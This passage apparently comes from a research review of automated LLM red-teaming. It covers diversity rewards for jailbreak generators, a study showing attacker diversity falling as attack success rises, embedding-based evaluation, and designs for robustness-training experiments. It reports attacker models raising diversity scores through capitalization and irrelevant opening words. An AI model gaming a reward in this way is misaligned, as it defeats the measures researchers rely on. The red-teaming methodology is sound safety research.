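A stronger design is to vary coverage while keeping the amount of data fixed. Damianakis and Psounis cite *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that, at a fixed training size, covering more jailbreak skills improves robustness to unseen attacks. Size therefore can't explain the improvement, though prompts that use different skills could also differ in difficulty. *AUTOPI* doesn't test whether coverage improves training, because Damianakis and Psounis did not train a model on the attacks they collected. They leave a comparison with matched training budgets to future work.

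### When the score becomes the target

A generator rewarded for diversity may raise its score without producing any new requests or tactics to test. Damianakis and Psounis cite *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen and colleagues, 2025), which reports that attackers raised token-based and embedding-based diversity scores by changing capitalization and adding irrelevant opening words.

A reward can also stop discouraging repetition if it is based on a prompt's average similarity to all earlier prompts. With *n* earlier prompts, one more can change the average by at most 2/(*n* + 1), so the reward stagnates as the history grows. *DiveR-CT* (2025), a method for training red-teaming models, addresses this problem.

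If a new prompt has an average similarity of 0.10 to the history, its novelty reward is 0.90. If the history contains 100 prompts and the generator repeats the new one 100 times, the reward for another copy falls to 0.45. With a history of 10,000 prompts, it falls only to 0.89. *DiveR-CT* therefore compares each prompt with its nearest neighbours. If only the closest neighbour counts, the reward for a second copy is zero, however long the history is.

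Without any reward for diversity, variety can fall as attacks improve. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, alternately trained an attacker (Qwen2.5-14B) and a defender (Phi-4-mini) in three runs. The attacker earned a reward only for success. After each update, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 AdvBench requests, and Tava compared their spread with that of the untrained attacker:

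diversity retained = Σ *d*(*b*, trained) / Σ *d*(*b*, untrained)

*d*(*b*) is the mean cosine distance between the attacks written for request *b*. After 24 attacker updates, the three runs retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their original diversity, while the attacker's first-attempt success rate against the original defender rose by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points.

In two runs the measure rose before falling, to 1.41 in one and 1.66 in the other, so a shorter experiment could have found that training increases variety. Tava set a criterion in advance that required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below 0.75 while attacks remained effective. All three runs met it after round 12, but none did at the checks after rounds 4 and 8.

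Tava decided to stop there after seeing intermediate intervals below 0.75 in all three runs. Tava calls the final intervals nominal, meaning that their stated 95% confidence doesn't account for this decision. Using newly generated attacks for the final checks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because diversity in one run had fallen earlier and then recovered.

The requests stayed the same throughout, so the measure covers phrasing and tactics but not the range of harms. The experiment also had no run with a fixed defender and none with a reward for variety, so it can't show whether the narrowing comes from the reward, the changing defender or both.

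### Judging a generator with a second measure

A generator trained to raise a diversity score from one embedding model could learn to add capital letters because they increase distance in that model. If the same model is then used for evaluation, the capitals will count as diversity. The evaluator needs a measure that was not used to train the generator or select the prompts.

Even without such optimisation, the choice of embedding model can change a ranking. Damianakis and Psounis compared equal numbers of successful attacks from their broad search and a rival method, PIMiner. Over all scenarios, the two had level diversity scores with one embedding model and PIMiner scored higher with the other, although the broad search covered more techniques. On the harder scenarios, where the benchmark's fixed attack had failed, the broad search scored higher with both models.

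A second embedding model is only a partial check, because two models trained on similar text may share blind spots. Counts of requests or tactics are harder to manipulate with surface changes, as Damianakis and Psounis argue, but a generator can learn to inflate these counts when an automatic labeller produces them. People who label a sample of prompts without knowing their source provide a more independent check.

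### Isolating diversity from size and quality

Researchers could isolate the effect of diversity on training by building sets of equal size from a pool of prompts that people have labelled by request, phrasing and tactic. The sets would differ only in how many distinct requests they contain.

| Training set | Requests | Phrasings per request | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
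| Medium | 500 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Broad | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |

All three sets should have the same category shares, tactics and distribution of prompt lengths. Researchers could equalise difficulty by matching the sets on how often the untrained model answers their prompts. The safe answers should come from one source, and every model should train for the same number of steps with the same harmless prompts. Repeating the experiment with 500 and 8,000 prompts would show how much extra data has the same effect as a given increase in diversity. A parallel experiment could keep the requests the same and vary the tactics.

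The tests should use new requests in familiar categories, requests in categories that the researchers left out of training, and requests that use unfamiliar tactics. Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones would show whether a model had merely learned to refuse more.

One training run per set would not be enough. When Kumar and colleagues repeated standard training with three random seeds, the failure rate on AdvBench had a standard deviation of 10.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B but only 1.0 for Llama-3-8B. Detecting a five-point difference between two kinds of set with 80% power would take about 67 runs for each kind of set at the larger standard deviation, but only a few at the smaller one. Researchers should also draw several different sets at each level of diversity, because a single narrow set might happen to contain unusually useful requests.

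To check whether diversity scores predict better tests, researchers could draw many sets of 200 prompts from a large labelled pool, choosing some sets at random, some for high embedding spread and some for category coverage. They would run each set on several models that had no part in the selection and compare the results with those from the rest of the pool. If high-spread sets revealed a model's weakest categories no more often than random sets did, the spread score would have no value for choosing test prompts.
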